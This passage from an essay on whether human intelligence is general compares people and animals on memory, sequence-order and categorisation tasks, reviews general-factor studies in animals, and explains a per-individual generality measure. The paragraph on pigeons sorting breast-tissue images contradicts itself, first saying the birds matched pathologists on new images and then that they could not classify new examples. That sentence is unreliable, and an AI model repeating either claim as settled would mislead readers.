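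Piantadosi, Tenenbaum and Goodman (2016), in *The Logical Primitives of Thought*, note that researchers typically assume the building blocks of thought in advance. Rule and colleagues accept that different building blocks would almost certainly have changed their results. *Quantification and the language of thought* instead tries to discover the building blocks through learning experiments, and argues from the results that people generalise over objects more readily than over features. If so, a rule such as "all the objects are red" would be easier to learn than an equally short rule about all the features of one object.

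## Comparing people and other animals on the same tasks

The experiments on rule learning depended on a measure of how simple each rule was. Comparing people with other species avoids the need for such a measure, because the animals' results give a second ranking of the tasks by difficulty. If rats do better at one task and people at another, one of the two species may have a learning bias, but the cause could also be different eyesight, appetite or practice. Many claims about clever or stupid animals have failed because one of these causes explained the result.

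### Tasks on which animals match or beat people

In 2007 the primatologists Sana Inoue and Tetsuro Matsuzawa reported that a young chimpanzee called Ayumu beat university students at a memory test. Five numerals between 1 and 9 appeared briefly on a touchscreen before white squares covered them, and the player had to touch the squares in the order of the numerals they hid. Someone guessing would succeed once in 120 attempts. According to *Chimp Champ*, a Science News report, Ayumu and the students both got about 80 per cent right at the longest exposure. When the numerals appeared for only 210 milliseconds, the students' accuracy fell to 40 per cent, while Ayumu's stayed close to 80.

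Ayumu had practised a great deal, while the students had not practised at all. Cantlon and Piantadosi's *Uniquely human intelligence arose from expanded information capacity* (2024) describes the chimpanzees' training as four 50-trial sessions a week for a year, or about 10,000 trials. In an experiment published in 2009, two people who practised the task became as accurate as Ayumu. A year later, Peter Cook and Margaret Wilson reported that two practised students had done substantially better than him. Two people are enough to show that a human brain can do the task, but not how much practice most people would need. The original difference was an effect of training, so it is not evidence of a deficit in human memory.

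With six numerals, the chimpanzees were right 65 per cent of the time and people 80 per cent. In a blog post on the dispute, *Humans 1, Chimps 0*, Collins estimates that chimpanzees' working memory holds only about two items. But the numeral task may understate their working memory. *Sequence Order in the Range 1 to 19 by Chimpanzees* reports that chimpanzees made more mistakes with longer lists even when the numerals stayed in view. Some of their errors therefore come from difficulty with the numerals themselves, which people have used since childhood.

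There is a stronger case that pigeons beat people at the Monty Hall game, which comes from an American television show. A prize is behind one of three doors. The player picks a door, and the host, who knows where the prize is, opens another door with no prize behind it. The player can then stay with the first door or switch to the other closed one. *Why Humans Fail in Solving the Monty Hall Dilemma* explains that the first choice is right a third of the time, so staying wins one game in three and switching wins two in three.

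In 2010 Walter Herbranson and Julia Schroeder had pigeons and people play a version of this game many times. *Old and New Approaches to Animal Cognition* (Bräuer, Hanus and colleagues, 2020) reports that the pigeons switched on nearly every trial, while people tended to choose each option about as often as it won. Someone who did this exactly would switch in two-thirds of games and win 2/3 × 2/3 + 1/3 × 1/3 = 5/9 of them, or 56 per cent, compared with 67 per cent for always switching.

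Bräuer and colleagues suggest that people were looking for a strategy that would win every time, although none exists. A person who works out the odds can switch from the first game, so the gap is in how people learn from wins and losses. Looking for an exact rule probably helps people with tasks that have one, such as the list programs.

The same habit may explain the results of an experiment in which rats and people learned to sort pictures into categories. When a simple rule defined the categories, both species sorted new pictures equally well. When the categories depended on a combination of features that didn't fit a simple rule, the rats did better. People kept trying to find rules, while the rats seemed to go by overall similarity. The rats' better performance on the second kind of category is fairly good evidence of a human learning bias.

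Pigeons can also learn to sort medical images. Levenson, Krupinski and colleagues (2015), in *Pigeons (Columba livia) as Trainable Observers of Pathology and Radiology Breast Cancer*, used food rewards to train them to tell benign from malignant breast tissue. According to Bräuer and colleagues, the birds became as accurate as experienced human pathologists, even on new images. But they only memorised the training pictures of suspicious masses in mammograms, so they could not classify new examples. The experiment suggests that a skill that takes experts years to acquire can depend mostly on ordinary pattern recognition, though it doesn't show that people do the task badly.

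Goldfeder and colleagues give echolocation as an example of something many animals do better than people. A bat's call at 50 kilohertz, well above the range of human hearing, has a wavelength of about 7 millimetres, short enough to bounce off a moth. A person's tongue click at 4 kilohertz has a wavelength of almost 9 centimetres, so most of the sound passes round the moth. Some blind people do use such clicks to detect walls and parked cars. People are far worse than bats at echolocation, but much of the gap comes from human ears and voices and is weak evidence of how well people could learn from the echoes if they heard them.

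Whether people remember more than other animals depends on the task. Food-storing birds probably do have a specialised memory. Clark's nutcrackers and marsh tits can remember more than 100 hiding places for months, which Bräuer and colleagues say far exceeds average human memory. But people are much better than baboons at remembering pictures. Cantlon and Piantadosi cite an experiment in which people learned more than 2,500 pictures in about five hours, while baboons took three to five years to learn between 3,500 and 5,000.

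Even the choice of reward can change which species looks better. People are reputed to be more patient than other primates, mainly because experimenters usually offered them money. They were much less patient when the reward was food, and in one test chimpanzees waited longer for food than human adults did.

### Telling AB from BA

People outperform other animals by the widest margins on some tasks that look trivial. In a sequence discrimination task, an animal sees or hears two or more stimuli, one after the other, and has to respond differently depending on their order. For example, it might have to press one button if a blue screen appears before a yellow one, and another button if the yellow screen appears first. In one comparison that Cantlon and Piantadosi cite, people took 30 trials to reach 90 per cent accuracy and macaques took 400.

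In 2017 Stefano Ghirlanda, Johan Lind and Magnus Enquist proposed that only humans remember the order of stimuli faithfully. Watanabe and Tsuji (2026) explain in *Budgerigars show limited learning in a visual XYX/XXY sequence task* that the proposal came from a review of 108 experiments on 14 species. A later experiment with bonobos, among the closest living relatives of humans, seemed to support it. After an average of 2,370 trials, the bonobos still couldn't tell blue-yellow from yellow-blue, blue-blue and yellow-yellow.

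Ghirlanda and his colleagues argued that other animals have only a memory trace of each stimulus, which fades with time. Suppose a trace starts at strength 1 and falls to 0.5 by the end of the next stimulus. After the sequence AB, the trace of A is 0.5 and the trace of B is 1. After BA, these values are reversed. An animal could therefore tell the two sequences apart without storing their order, just as someone might guess which of two cups of tea was poured first by feeling which is cooler.

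The model also predicts which pairs animals will confuse. The two strengths can serve as coordinates on a map, where sequences that lie close together are hard to tell apart:

| Pair | Traces of A and B after the first | Traces of A and B after the second | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| AB and A alone | 0.5 and 1 | 1 and 0 | 1.12 |
| AB and BA | 0.5 and 1 | 1 and 0.5 | 0.71 |
| AB and B alone | 0.5 and 1 | 0 and 1 | 0.50 |

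An animal that relied on traces would find the last pair hardest, because the most recent stimulus is B in both cases and the trace of A has faded. A learner that stored the sequence itself would find all three pairs about equally hard. The hypothesis is therefore more precise than the claim that animals are bad at sequences. It is also compatible with animals succeeding slowly and with mistakes, so an animal that can tell AB from BA does not refute it.

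### Chimpanzees, children and a blocked tube

In *Humans may not have a uniquely enhanced sequence memory* (2025), Reindl, Seed and colleagues suspected that animals fail sequence-memory tasks partly because they don't realise that the order matters. Nothing about a blue screen followed by a yellow one suggests that the left button will bring food. People have spent their lives with words, music and instructions, so they are more likely to look for a sequence without any hint.

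Reindl and colleagues designed a task in which the order of two events has a physical effect. An experimenter drops two things, one after the other, into an opaque tube that stands on a box. A ball of paper towel blocks the tube, so food dropped after it stays inside. Food that goes in first falls into the box, out of reach. The animal should point to the tube only when the towel goes in first and the food second. After food then towel, two towels, or two pieces of food, it should choose a smaller reward from another box. In the causal version, the experimenter then turns the tube upside down and any food inside falls out. In the other version, the experimenter leaves the tube alone and takes the reward from a separate box, so the order predicts the reward but doesn't appear to cause it.

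People did better when they could see the cause. Adults averaged 81 per cent correct with the causal link and 69 per cent without it, and children aged 3 to 11 averaged 78 and 52 per cent. Without the link, the children showed no clear improvement with age until they were 11. People, at least when they are young, therefore also find it hard to work out that a task is about order.

The results for chimpanzees were less clear. Five passed the training for the causal version, and three of them completed the planned 300 test trials, but none reached the required accuracy by then. One, Masindi, reached it after 324 trials. Two chimpanzees started the test in the other version, but neither finished it, so the results don't show whether the causal link helped.

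Reindl and colleagues point out that Masindi learned much faster than the bonobos, who had failed after seven times as many trials, and faster than capuchin monkeys, who had needed between 820 and 2,520 trials in an earlier experiment. However, her 324 trials do not include her training with single objects, which took the chimpanzees in this version 166 trials on average. She was also the youngest chimpanzee in the group and may have been unusually attentive. The monkeys did not reach the test, perhaps because they could not resist pointing at food they had just seen.

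In November 2025, three of the researchers behind the sequence hypothesis or the bonobo experiment replied with several colleagues in *Results from Reindl et al. (2025) support rather than challenge the sequence* (Lind, Wartel and colleagues, 2025). They argued that a task most apes and monkeys failed was further evidence for the hypothesis. They noted that people learned much faster than Masindi, and that the trace model might explain her success. They recommended testing animals on pairs such as AB and A, AB and BA, and AB and B, because the pairs' order of difficulty would be more informative than the number of trials.

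Lind and colleagues are right that the gap remains large, and Reindl and colleagues say so too. But the speed of human learning is hard to judge from this experiment. People had only 12 test trials, and just 3 of the 39 adults in the causal version reached the standard for having learned the task. The causal version also has a weakness as a test of memory for order, because someone who pictures the tube after each step only has to remember whether it is blocked and whether it contains food, not the sequence of steps. Even quick success by many chimpanzees would therefore not have settled the dispute.

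### Macaques, a bonobo and budgerigars

Two experiments published in late 2026 tested whether animals use what they have learned about order. In *Can monkeys and apes use sequence order to resolve perceptual ambiguity?*, Antoun, Murugan and colleagues (2026) worked with two macaques and Kanzi, a bonobo who had learned to communicate with symbols. The animals first learned to classify shapes as rounded, squared or pointed, which took the macaques about 30,000 trials each. They then learned to touch one shape of each kind in that order. After about 5,000 to 6,000 more trials, they got the whole order right 56 to 66 per cent of the time, compared with 17 per cent for guessing.

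The researchers then replaced one of the three shapes with an ambiguous one, such as one halfway between rounded and squared. If it replaced the rounded shape, the animal had to touch it first. People who do this task tend to classify the ambiguous shape afterwards as rounded if it replaced the rounded shape, and as squared if it replaced the squared one. The animals showed no such tendency. Kanzi and one of the macaques leaned slightly the other way, perhaps because they chose the kind of shape they had just seen.

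These animals could act in a fixed order, at least when all the shapes were in view, but they did not use the order to interpret what they saw. Antoun and colleagues warn against drawing conclusions about whole species from three animals, especially since three other bonobos dropped out during training. People might also have silently named the shapes as they touched them and remembered the names, in which case the difference would come from language rather than a better memory for order.

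Kanzi's earlier record also fits poorly with a strict version of the hypothesis. Cantlon and Piantadosi report that Kanzi, a bonobo with language training, could use word order to distinguish a request to put water in the coke from a request to put coke in the water. He had trouble with a request to give someone both peas and sweet potatoes, in which the order of the foods doesn't matter but there is more to remember.

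Watanabe and Tsuji trained four budgerigars to distinguish patterns such as car-flower-car from patterns such as car-car-flower, using pictures shown one after another on a screen. Two birds never learned the first set of ten sequences, despite 10,068 and 17,194 trials. A third learned it but failed when the set grew to 16 sequences. The fourth, Zeze, learned both sets and was then tested on sequences of new pictures. He responded correctly to half of the 12 pairs and got the other half the wrong way round. He seemed to be following the position of particular pictures rather than the pattern.

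Eight of the ten students who did a shorter version reached ten correct answers in a row, after an average of 28.5 trials. Those eight then correctly classified all 24 sequences of new pictures. The other two got 14 and 15 right, little better than guessing.

In an earlier experiment, however, five of six budgerigars had learned the same two patterns with sounds and immediately applied them to new sounds. Budgerigars learn new calls throughout their lives, so they may be able to process sequences of sounds in a way that doesn't extend to pictures. With so few birds, the visual task might also have been unsuitable in some way that nobody noticed. In either case, the failure with pictures doesn't show that budgerigars cannot learn patterns of order. The trace model does not distinguish between the senses, and it does not obviously explain the success with new sounds.

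Lotem and Halpern (2025), in *Evolution of diverse (and advanced) cognitive abilities through adaptive fine-tuning of learning*, point out that the trace model also doesn't explain why animals improve so slowly, since the traces of AB and BA differ as much on the first trial as on the five-hundredth. They think animals gradually form a lasting memory of each combination. In most species, BA activates the memory for AB almost as strongly as AB does, and the difference becomes large enough to be useful only after many repetitions.

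On this account, humans have the same mechanism, but evolution has tuned it to be sensitive to order. Greater sensitivity has a drawback, because an animal that treats every order as a different event is slower to notice that the same things keep occurring together. The account is plausible and could explain why a species that learns songs or calls is better with sounds, but Lotem and Halpern have not yet tested it against the data as thoroughly as Ghirlanda and his colleagues tested theirs.

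### Macphail's challenge

In the 1980s the psychologist Euan Macphail argued that no one had shown any difference in intelligence among non-human vertebrates. A fish, a pigeon and a monkey might perform differently because the experimenter's lights, levers or rewards suited one of them better. Macphail proposed assuming equal intelligence until someone had ruled out such causes. He made an exception for humans because he thought language set them apart.

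Rats provided one of Macphail's best examples. In a learning-set task, an animal repeatedly has to find out which of two new objects hides food. After the first try, it can get every later choice right by staying with the object it chose if it found food there and switching if it didn't. Zentall (2021) reports in *Macphail (1987) Revisited* that monkeys improved from about 65 to 98 per cent correct on the second try after about 60 pairs of objects, while rats reached only about 75 per cent after 78 pairs. But rats depend more on smell than sight, and when experimenters used odours instead of objects, the rats improved almost as well as the monkeys had.

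Colombo and Scarf (2020), in *Are There Differences in “Intelligence” Between Nonhuman Species?*, give a similar example with pigeons. A bird sees a picture and then has to choose which of two others matches it. Pigeons that learned with two pictures and paid little attention to the first one shown memorised the possible layouts and failed with new pictures. When the experimenters used three pictures, which have 12 layouts instead of four, and made the birds peck the first one shown 20 times, the birds did as well on new pictures as monkeys, which needed neither change.

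Macphail's position is hard to refute because researchers can always adjust another condition. Colombo and Scarf conclude that non-human vertebrates have the same kinds of ability but differ in how much help they need to show them. If one species succeeds under almost any conditions and another only after researchers have spent decades on the details, the two species still differ, and a general learner should need less help.

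For years, chimpanzees seemed unable to understand what others could see, because experimenters tested whether they would beg for food from a person who could see them. When two chimpanzees competed for the same food, they took account of what the rival could see. Bräuer and colleagues argue that competing for food had mattered to wild chimpanzees, whereas begging from humans never had. Success under any fair conditions is therefore evidence of an ability, even if the animal has failed another test, because that test may have been unsuitable.

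### More capacity, or an adaptation for culture

Cantlon and Piantadosi attribute people's better performance to a general increase in the amount of information the brain can store and pass between its systems. They argue against explanations that depend on one special ability, such as grammar or reading other people's minds. Other primates show at least some of each proposed ability, and people also do better at tasks unrelated to any of them.

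One task is to pick the odd one out of three wooden objects to find food. To reach 90 per cent accuracy, monkeys took 3,508 trials and chimpanzees 2,208, while cats and raccoons were still guessing after 4,800. Children aged three to five took 203 trials on average and six-year-olds took 96. People's memories of what they have just seen also last longer. In one kind of test, pigeons' memories fade about three times as fast as monkeys', and monkeys' about three times as fast as people's.

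Trial counts are a doubtful measure of capacity, however. Zentall reports that pigeons learned hardly anything when they had to find the odd one among three coloured keys, but learned quickly with five and very quickly with 25. The odd key stood out more clearly among more keys, even though more keys should have put a heavier load on a small memory. Some of the difference between children and raccoons might likewise come from how the objects looked to them.

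The argument needs a small difference in capacity to have large effects, and Cantlon and Piantadosi give a simple reason why it could. A learner that can hold only three items sees ABA and cannot notice the repetition in ABAB, while a learner that can hold four can detect this new kind of pattern. They also cite a theorem showing that a computer whose memory grows extremely slowly with the length of the input cannot check, for example, whether a string of As is followed by an equal number of Bs. The theorem is less convincing than the ABAB example because it does not separate monkeys from people, since neither has a memory that grows with the input.

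In a 2007 study, a group led by Esther Herrmann gave the same set of tests to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 children aged about two and a half. In tests about the physical world, such as finding hidden rewards, comparing quantities and using a stick to reach something, the children and the chimpanzees both got about 68 per cent right. In social tests, such as copying a solution or finding a reward from someone's gestures, the children got about 74 per cent right and the apes about a third.

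Herrmann and her colleagues inferred that humans have evolved special skills for learning from others, which children use to acquire their culture's knowledge. By adulthood, they are far ahead in physical tasks as well. If humans simply had more general capacity, the children should have led in both kinds of test.

Cantlon and Piantadosi reply that copying is especially demanding because the learner has to keep up with another individual's pace. They cite a three-stage puzzle box. Some chimpanzees and capuchins learned the first two stages by watching others, but only children learned all three. They also note that apes can do most of what a child can until the child is about three, when children's greater capacity begins to show. That would explain why Herrmann's group found no difference in the physical tests, but it makes the large difference in the social tests harder to explain.

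Alternatively, the social tests may have favoured the children. The apes had to learn from members of another species, and in the wild they rarely tell each other about food. Bräuer and colleagues are therefore not surprised that apes do badly with human pointing gestures. Researchers could separate the two explanations by testing whether children keep their lead on social tasks when the apes watch other apes, and when each social task is matched with a physical task that demands as much memory.

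The sequence experiments do not clearly favour either explanation. People learned to tell meaningless pictures apart by their order, which has little to do with learning from others. A larger general capacity could explain this, but so could a special memory for order or a lifetime in a culture full of sequences. Budgerigars' success with sounds is harder to explain by general capacity, since the birds tested with sounds have the same kind of brain as those tested with pictures. Cantlon and Piantadosi allow that capacity can vary with the type of information, but then it would have to be measured separately for each type before the theory could predict much.

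Small and unusual samples make every answer less certain. According to an entry on uniquely human cognition in OECS, an online encyclopedia of cognitive science, groups of chimpanzees differ more from one another in social tolerance than chimpanzees supposedly differ from other species. Psychologists have also drawn many conclusions about humans from studies of students in rich countries.

These explanations give little support to Goldfeder and colleagues' claim that people adapt well only within the range of tasks they evolved to address. If people have more general capacity, their advantage should extend to any task that needs it, including arbitrary ones with wooden blocks. If people instead evolved a dedicated skill for learning from others, they would be specialised in that sense. But people can teach each other almost anything, so a species with that skill could learn a much wider range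 of tasks than one without it.

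## Whether different abilities rise and fall together

Researchers can also look for dedicated mechanisms by comparing individuals of one species. If people who remember word lists well also tend to be good at arithmetic and jigsaw puzzles, the three skills may depend on shared machinery. If each skill has its own mechanism, ability in one should not predict ability in the others, and if the mechanisms compete for energy or brain tissue, people who are strong in one should be weak in another. Human abilities do correlate with each other, and those of other animals seem to do so more weakly. However, separate mechanisms can also produce this pattern, and it does not show how wide a range of tasks anyone can do.

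### Why abilities might be separate

Goldfeder and colleagues argue that limited resources predictably lead to specialisation. They cite ecologists who hold that a generalist organism has traits suited to several environments but never the ideal combination for any one of them. An organism that gets better in one niche often gets worse in others, so natural selection tends to favour a close fit to local conditions. Goldfeder and colleagues extend this reasoning to companies, AI models and human minds, and describe human intelligence as "a collection of specialized capabilities".

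The reasoning is less convincing for minds than for bodies. An insect cannot change its mouthparts when a new plant appears, but a person can learn a new card game in an afternoon with the same brain. Learning involves trade-offs too, since an hour spent practising chess can't be spent practising the piano, but these result from the person's choices rather than from evolution.

*The evolution of general intelligence* (Burkart, Schubiger and van Schaik, 2017) summarises a more detailed case for separate mechanisms, made by the evolutionary psychologists Leda Cosmides and John Tooby. They argue that when the same problem affects survival for many generations, selection favours an inborn solution, such as a food-storing bird's memory for hiding places. They also argue that a general-purpose reasoner would take too long to consider every possible action, and would have to work out which facts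 matter and learn from very few examples.

Burkart and her co-authors accept that a general mind needs guidance, but they think it can get this without a module for each problem. A young ape that watches what its mother eats, for example, doesn't have to test every plant in the forest. They also point out that practice can make a learned skill, such as solving simple equations, as fast and effortless as an inborn one, and they call these learned skills "secondary modules". Speed and ease are therefore poor evidence that a mechanism evolved for a particular skill.

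### Extracting a general factor

In the early twentieth century the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that people who did well on one mental test usually did well on others. He explained this with a single underlying factor, *g*. A small study of birds shows how researchers calculate such a factor. In *Investigating the relationship between physical cognitive tasks and a social cognitive task*, Blackburn, Ashton and colleagues (2024) gave wild Australian magpies four tasks with cheese as the reward. The birds had to learn which of two shades of a colour marked the food, remember where the food was over three days, choose the larger of two amounts, and find cheese after watching a person hide it.

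The table shows how closely the birds' rankings agreed on each pair of tasks. A correlation of 1 means the same ranking on both tasks, and 0 means no relation.

| | Place memory | Colour learning | Larger amount | Loading on the first component |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Place memory | | | | 0.75 |
| Colour learning | 0.12 | | | 0.79 |
| Larger amount | 0.18 | 0.13 | | 0.63 |
| Watching a person | 0.08 | 0.08 | −0.06 | 0.29 |

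The last column comes from principal component analysis, which combines the four scores into one weighted sum, with the weights chosen so that the sum matches the separate tests as closely as possible overall. A test's loading is its correlation with that sum, and the square of the loading is the share of the test's variation that the sum accounts for. That share is 62 per cent (0.79²) for colour learning and averages 41 per cent over the four tests.

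Burkart and colleagues give about 40 per cent as the usual figure for *g* in humans. This is similar to the magpies' figure, but the two aren't directly comparable because the percentage depends on the number of tests. If *k* tests all correlate with one another at *r*, the first component accounts for (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*)/*k* of the variation. Four unrelated tests would give 25 per cent, and four tests with correlations of 0.2 would give 40. Full IQ tests typically have 11 to 17 parts, according to Flaim and Blaisdell's *Evidence for a general cognitive structure in pigeons (Columba livia)* (2024). With 14 parts, a figure of 40 per cent requires an average correlation of about 0.35. Human abilities are therefore much more closely related than those of the magpies, for which no individual correlation was statistically significant.

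The human *g* factor also predicts school results and job performance, and its correlation with working memory is about 0.72. Psychologists still disagree about its cause. Flaim and Blaisdell describe one theory in which most tests draw on several of the same processes, such as attention and memory, and another in which one weak process limits the rest. Burkart and colleagues describe a third, in which abilities start out independent and help one another as a child grows. For instance, a child who reads well can learn more arithmetic from books.

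A strong *g* factor is compatible with a mind made entirely of modules. Banerjee, Chabris and colleagues (2009), in *General Intelligence in Another Primate*, argue that a difference between individuals that affects all brain tissue could make separate modules better or worse together. As a rough comparison, a car's brakes, headlights and engine each do one job, but an owner who neglects one probably neglects the others, so their condition would correlate across the cars in a car park.

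Positive correlations do not rule out trade-offs either. Households with expensive homes often have expensive cars because richer households can spend more on both. But any one household that spends more on its home has less left for a car. Similarly, people with more efficient brains might do better at everything even if each brain has to divide its resources among competing abilities. So although the *g* factor is good evidence that abilities are at least partly related, it is poor evidence against the trade-off that Goldfeder and colleagues describe.

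### General factors in other animals

Studies of mice give the most consistent results. In most of the experiments that Burkart and colleagues review, a general factor accounts for 30 to 40 per cent of the variation in mice's scores. Training the mice's working memory raised their general performance, which suggests that the factor reflects a real property of the mice.

The evidence from primates is weaker. Banerjee and colleagues gave 22 cotton-top tamarins, small South American monkeys, up to 11 tasks, such as reaching around a transparent barrier for food and telling quantities apart. The loadings ranged from 0.25 to 0.54, so the general factor accounted for only about 13 per cent of the variation on average. The loadings could not be negative, because the model defined each one as the square root of a share of variance. A better test is whether the factor could predict which of two monkeys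 would do better on a task. It was right 64.5 per cent of the time, and only 2.4 per cent of simulations with random scores were more accurate.

Results from chimpanzees conflict. Esther Herrmann's group analysed individual differences in its tests of apes and young children and found no single general factor in either species. Another group later tested 99 chimpanzees on 13 of the same 16 tasks and did find one. Researchers nearly always find *g* in people, so its absence in the children suggests the tests were unsuitable for detecting it.

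In *A Modular Mind?* (2012), Amici, Barney and colleagues doubt that a single factor can explain primate performance. They suspect that many experimenters find *g* because their tasks are too alike, and note that the tasks in some mouse experiments were nearly all spatial. They analysed how 99 animals of seven species performed on 17 tasks in four domains: resisting an impulse, remembering where food was, following food as its container moved, and pulling the cloth or string that would bring food closer.

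Differences between species that held in every domain accounted for 17 per cent of the variation, and those that appeared only in particular domains accounted for another 17 per cent. Spider monkeys, for example, were better with cloths and strings than their other results predicted, and orangutans were better at resisting impulses. Consistent differences between individuals of the same species accounted for less than 4 per cent. Amici and colleagues conclude that primate minds are at least partly modular.

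Amici and colleagues' evidence for domain-specific differences between species is fairly good. Most of the experimenters tested only one domain, which could have exaggerated these differences, but when the team reanalysed the three monkey species that one person had tested, the domain-specific share was still 13 per cent. The result for individuals is less informative because many animals had only one to three trials at a task, too few to distinguish ability from luck.

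In birds, the results depend heavily on the choice of tests. An earlier study of the magpies used four non-social tasks and found a factor that accounted for 64.6 per cent of the variation. When Blackburn and colleagues added a task in which the birds watched a person hide food, that task loaded mostly on a separate component. They interpret this as a sign of two domains, but cautiously, because they had only one social task and a human demonstrated it. Male zebra finches with longer songs that were closer copies of their model did no better at other kinds of learning, according to *Variation in song structure does not predict associative learning performance*.

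van Horik, Langley and colleagues (2018), in *Intra-individual variation in performance on novel variants of similar tasks*, examined the problem directly. They gave 31 pheasant chicks nine tasks and found no significant general factor. They then tried all 84 ways of choosing six of the nine tasks, and 14 of these produced a significant factor, accounting for 28 to 35 per cent of the variation. A researcher who had happened to use one of those 14 sets could have reported general intelligence in pheasants.

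Flaim and Blaisdell's results with 22 pigeons similarly depended on a single task. All four tasks together gave two components, but when they left out the reaction-time task, the other three gave one component that resembled *g*. They left it out because they could not separate the time a pigeon took to decide from the time it took to move.

Van Horik and colleagues also suggest that if every task in a battery depends on associative learning, such as learning that a colour means food, a general factor in animals may reflect only that learning. Such overlap is hard to avoid because, as the review *Inhibitory control tests in non‐human animals* notes, a task never measures just one mental process. A test of whether an animal can stop following an old rule, for instance, also requires memory and attention.

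Burkart and colleagues concluded that the animal evidence increasingly supports general intelligence, combined with some inborn modules. In *How general is cognitive ability in non-human animals?* (2020), however, Poirier, Kozlovsky and colleagues combined 555 correlations between animals' cognitive abilities and found an average of 0.185, which they consider relatively weak support for general intelligence. With a correlation that low, scores on one task account for only about 3 per cent of the variation in scores on another. By the formula above, four tests with this average correlation would give a first component of 39 per cent, while 14 tests would give 24 per cent. The familiar figure of 40 per cent can therefore make animals' abilities look more unified than they are.

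Unreliable tests could also have lowered the average. If half the variation in each score is noise, a true correlation of 0.37 appears as 0.185. Animals can be distracted, full or frightened, and experimenters can seldom repeat a task as often as they would like. Poirier and colleagues' result is good evidence against a strong, easily measured *g* factor in animals, but it does not rule out a moderate one.

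### Why *g* is not a measure of generality

A general factor summarises differences within a group, so it can be strong in a group of specialists. Suppose someone installs the same chess program on 20 computers of different speeds and tests them on openings, endgames and tactical puzzles. The faster computers will tend to do better on all three, producing a strong general factor, although they can only play chess. In contrast, 20 identical copies of a program that could do every human job would show no general factor, because their scores would not differ.

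The factor also depends on which tests people choose. *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence* (Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues, 2021) notes that test designers usually leave out tasks that everyone passes or everyone fails, since these do not distinguish between individuals. If there are patterned tasks that no human can learn, as LeCun suspects, everyone would fail them, so they would not affect *g* even if a designer included them. A strong *g* factor in humans is therefore not evidence against his claim.

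### A measure for one individual

Hernández-Orallo and colleagues propose a measure of generality that does not require comparing an individual with a population. They call an individual fully general if it can do every task up to some level of difficulty, whatever the kind of task, and none beyond it. Two imaginary test-takers, Ivy and Omar, each face 16 tasks, with one numerical, one verbal, one musical and one spatial task at each of four levels of difficulty. Ivy solves every task at the two easiest levels. Omar solves every numerical and verbal task but no musical or spatial ones.

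| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Capability | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ivy | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Omar | 2 of 4 | 2 of 4 | 2 of 4 | 2 of 4 | 2 | 2 |

Both solve eight tasks, so an average score cannot tell them apart. The measure uses these quantities:

- ψ(h) is the share of tasks of difficulty *h* that the individual solves.
- Capability, Ψ, is the area under the graph of ψ(h). Treating each level as one unit wide gives 1 + 1 = 2 for Ivy and 4 × 0.5 = 2 for Omar.
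- *M* is the area under the graph of h × ψ(h), which gives more weight to success on harder tasks. It is 2 for Ivy and 4 for Omar.
- Spread is √(2M − Ψ²), which is √(4 − 4) = 0 for Ivy and √(8 − 4) = 2 for Omar. Generality is 1 divided by the spread.

Ivy's generality is infinite by this definition, so Hernández-Orallo and colleagues also use a scale from −1 to 1. Ivy scores 1 and Omar scores 0. Someone who solved everything at the two harder levels and nothing at the easier ones would score −1.

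Omar's specialisation shows up in the calculation because he fails easy tasks while solving hard ones. The calculation doesn't use the labels "musical" or "spatial", so nobody has to decide in advance which tasks belong to the same domain. However, someone who got half the answers right at every difficulty level by luck would have exactly the same score as Omar, so low generality can mean either specialisation or inconsistency.

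Hernández-Orallo and colleagues applied the measure to several existing and new sets of results. In these four, they based difficulty on features of the tasks themselves:

| Task | Test-takers | What made a task harder | Average generality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collecting dots in a maze | 496 people | Features of the maze | 0.31 |
| Completing letter series | 48 people | Length and running time of the program behind the series | 0.45 |
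| Recognising distorted pictures | People, macaques and six types of neural network | Amount of distortion | 0.54 |
| Remembering odours | 10 rats | Number of odours | 0.28 |

The maze results show that individuals can be very general without a dominant general factor, *g*, in the group's results. Some individuals were very general, although no factor accounted for more than about 12 per cent of the variation. Two programs that looked for regular steps through the alphabet solved some difficult letter series but failed simple ones with other patterns. They had high capability but were less general than most people. In picture recognition, people had both the highest capability and the highest generality.

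From results like these, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues suggest that humans tend to be more general than other animals and the machines of the time. But in one of their own examples, the randomly generated worlds where people and Q-learning had scored about the same, Q-learning was more general. The rats' low score might also be due to inconsistency, since a distracted rat could forget an easy odour.

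These scores describe generality only within each test. Someone who can complete many patterns of letters may still be unable to read a map. To compare people's generality across unrelated tasks, researchers would need a single scale of difficulty. They could not base it on how often people fail, because people would then mostly succeed at the tasks rated easy and look general whatever their biases. The letter series avoid this circularity because their difficulty comes from programs, and people's score of 0.45 shows that their success only partly followed this scale.

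The measure also leads to a different conclusion about limited resources than Goldfeder and colleagues reach. Suppose a task takes as many units of energy as its level. Ivy uses 12 units on her eight tasks, while Omar uses 20. With only 12 units, Omar could solve at most six tasks of his two kinds. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues infer that limited resources favour generality if all tasks are equally common and equally rewarded. Limited resources would favour specialisation if Omar seldom needed music or a sense of direction, or if solving easy numerical tasks made the harder ones take much less energy to learn.

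## How well perception fits its natural inputs, and what happens when they change

A brain with limited resources does best to prepare for the inputs it meets most often. The eye constantly receives edges, surfaces and faces, and almost never patterns like television static. If evolution or experience has tuned perception to common inputs, people should perform close to the best possible level on them and do worse when the inputs change. Experimenters have found that people come close to that level in some tasks and fall clearly short in others. People also adapt to some drastic changes in what they see, but nobody seems to have tested the scrambling that LeCun says they could not cope with.

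### The best use of noisy information

Researchers measure how close perception comes to the optimum by comparing people with an ideal observer, a calculation of the best performance the available information allows. Suppose someone judges the height of a small ridge by looking at it and by holding it between finger and thumb. They estimate 56 millimetres by sight and 53 by touch. Both senses are noisy, so repeated estimates of the same ridge would vary, with a standard deviation of 2 millimetres for sight and 4 for touch.

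The ideal observer weights each estimate by one divided by the square of its standard deviation. Here the weights are 1/4 for sight and 1/16 for touch, so sight counts four times as much.

| Method | Estimate | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Touch alone | 53 mm | 4.0 mm |
| Sight alone | 56 mm | 2.0 mm |
| Plain average of the two | 54.5 mm | 2.2 mm |
| Ideal observer: 0.8 × sight + 0.2 × touch | 55.4 mm | 1.8 mm |

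Averaging the two senses equally is less reliable than using sight alone, so combining them helps only if the weights are about right. This calculation assumes that their errors are independent and average out to zero.

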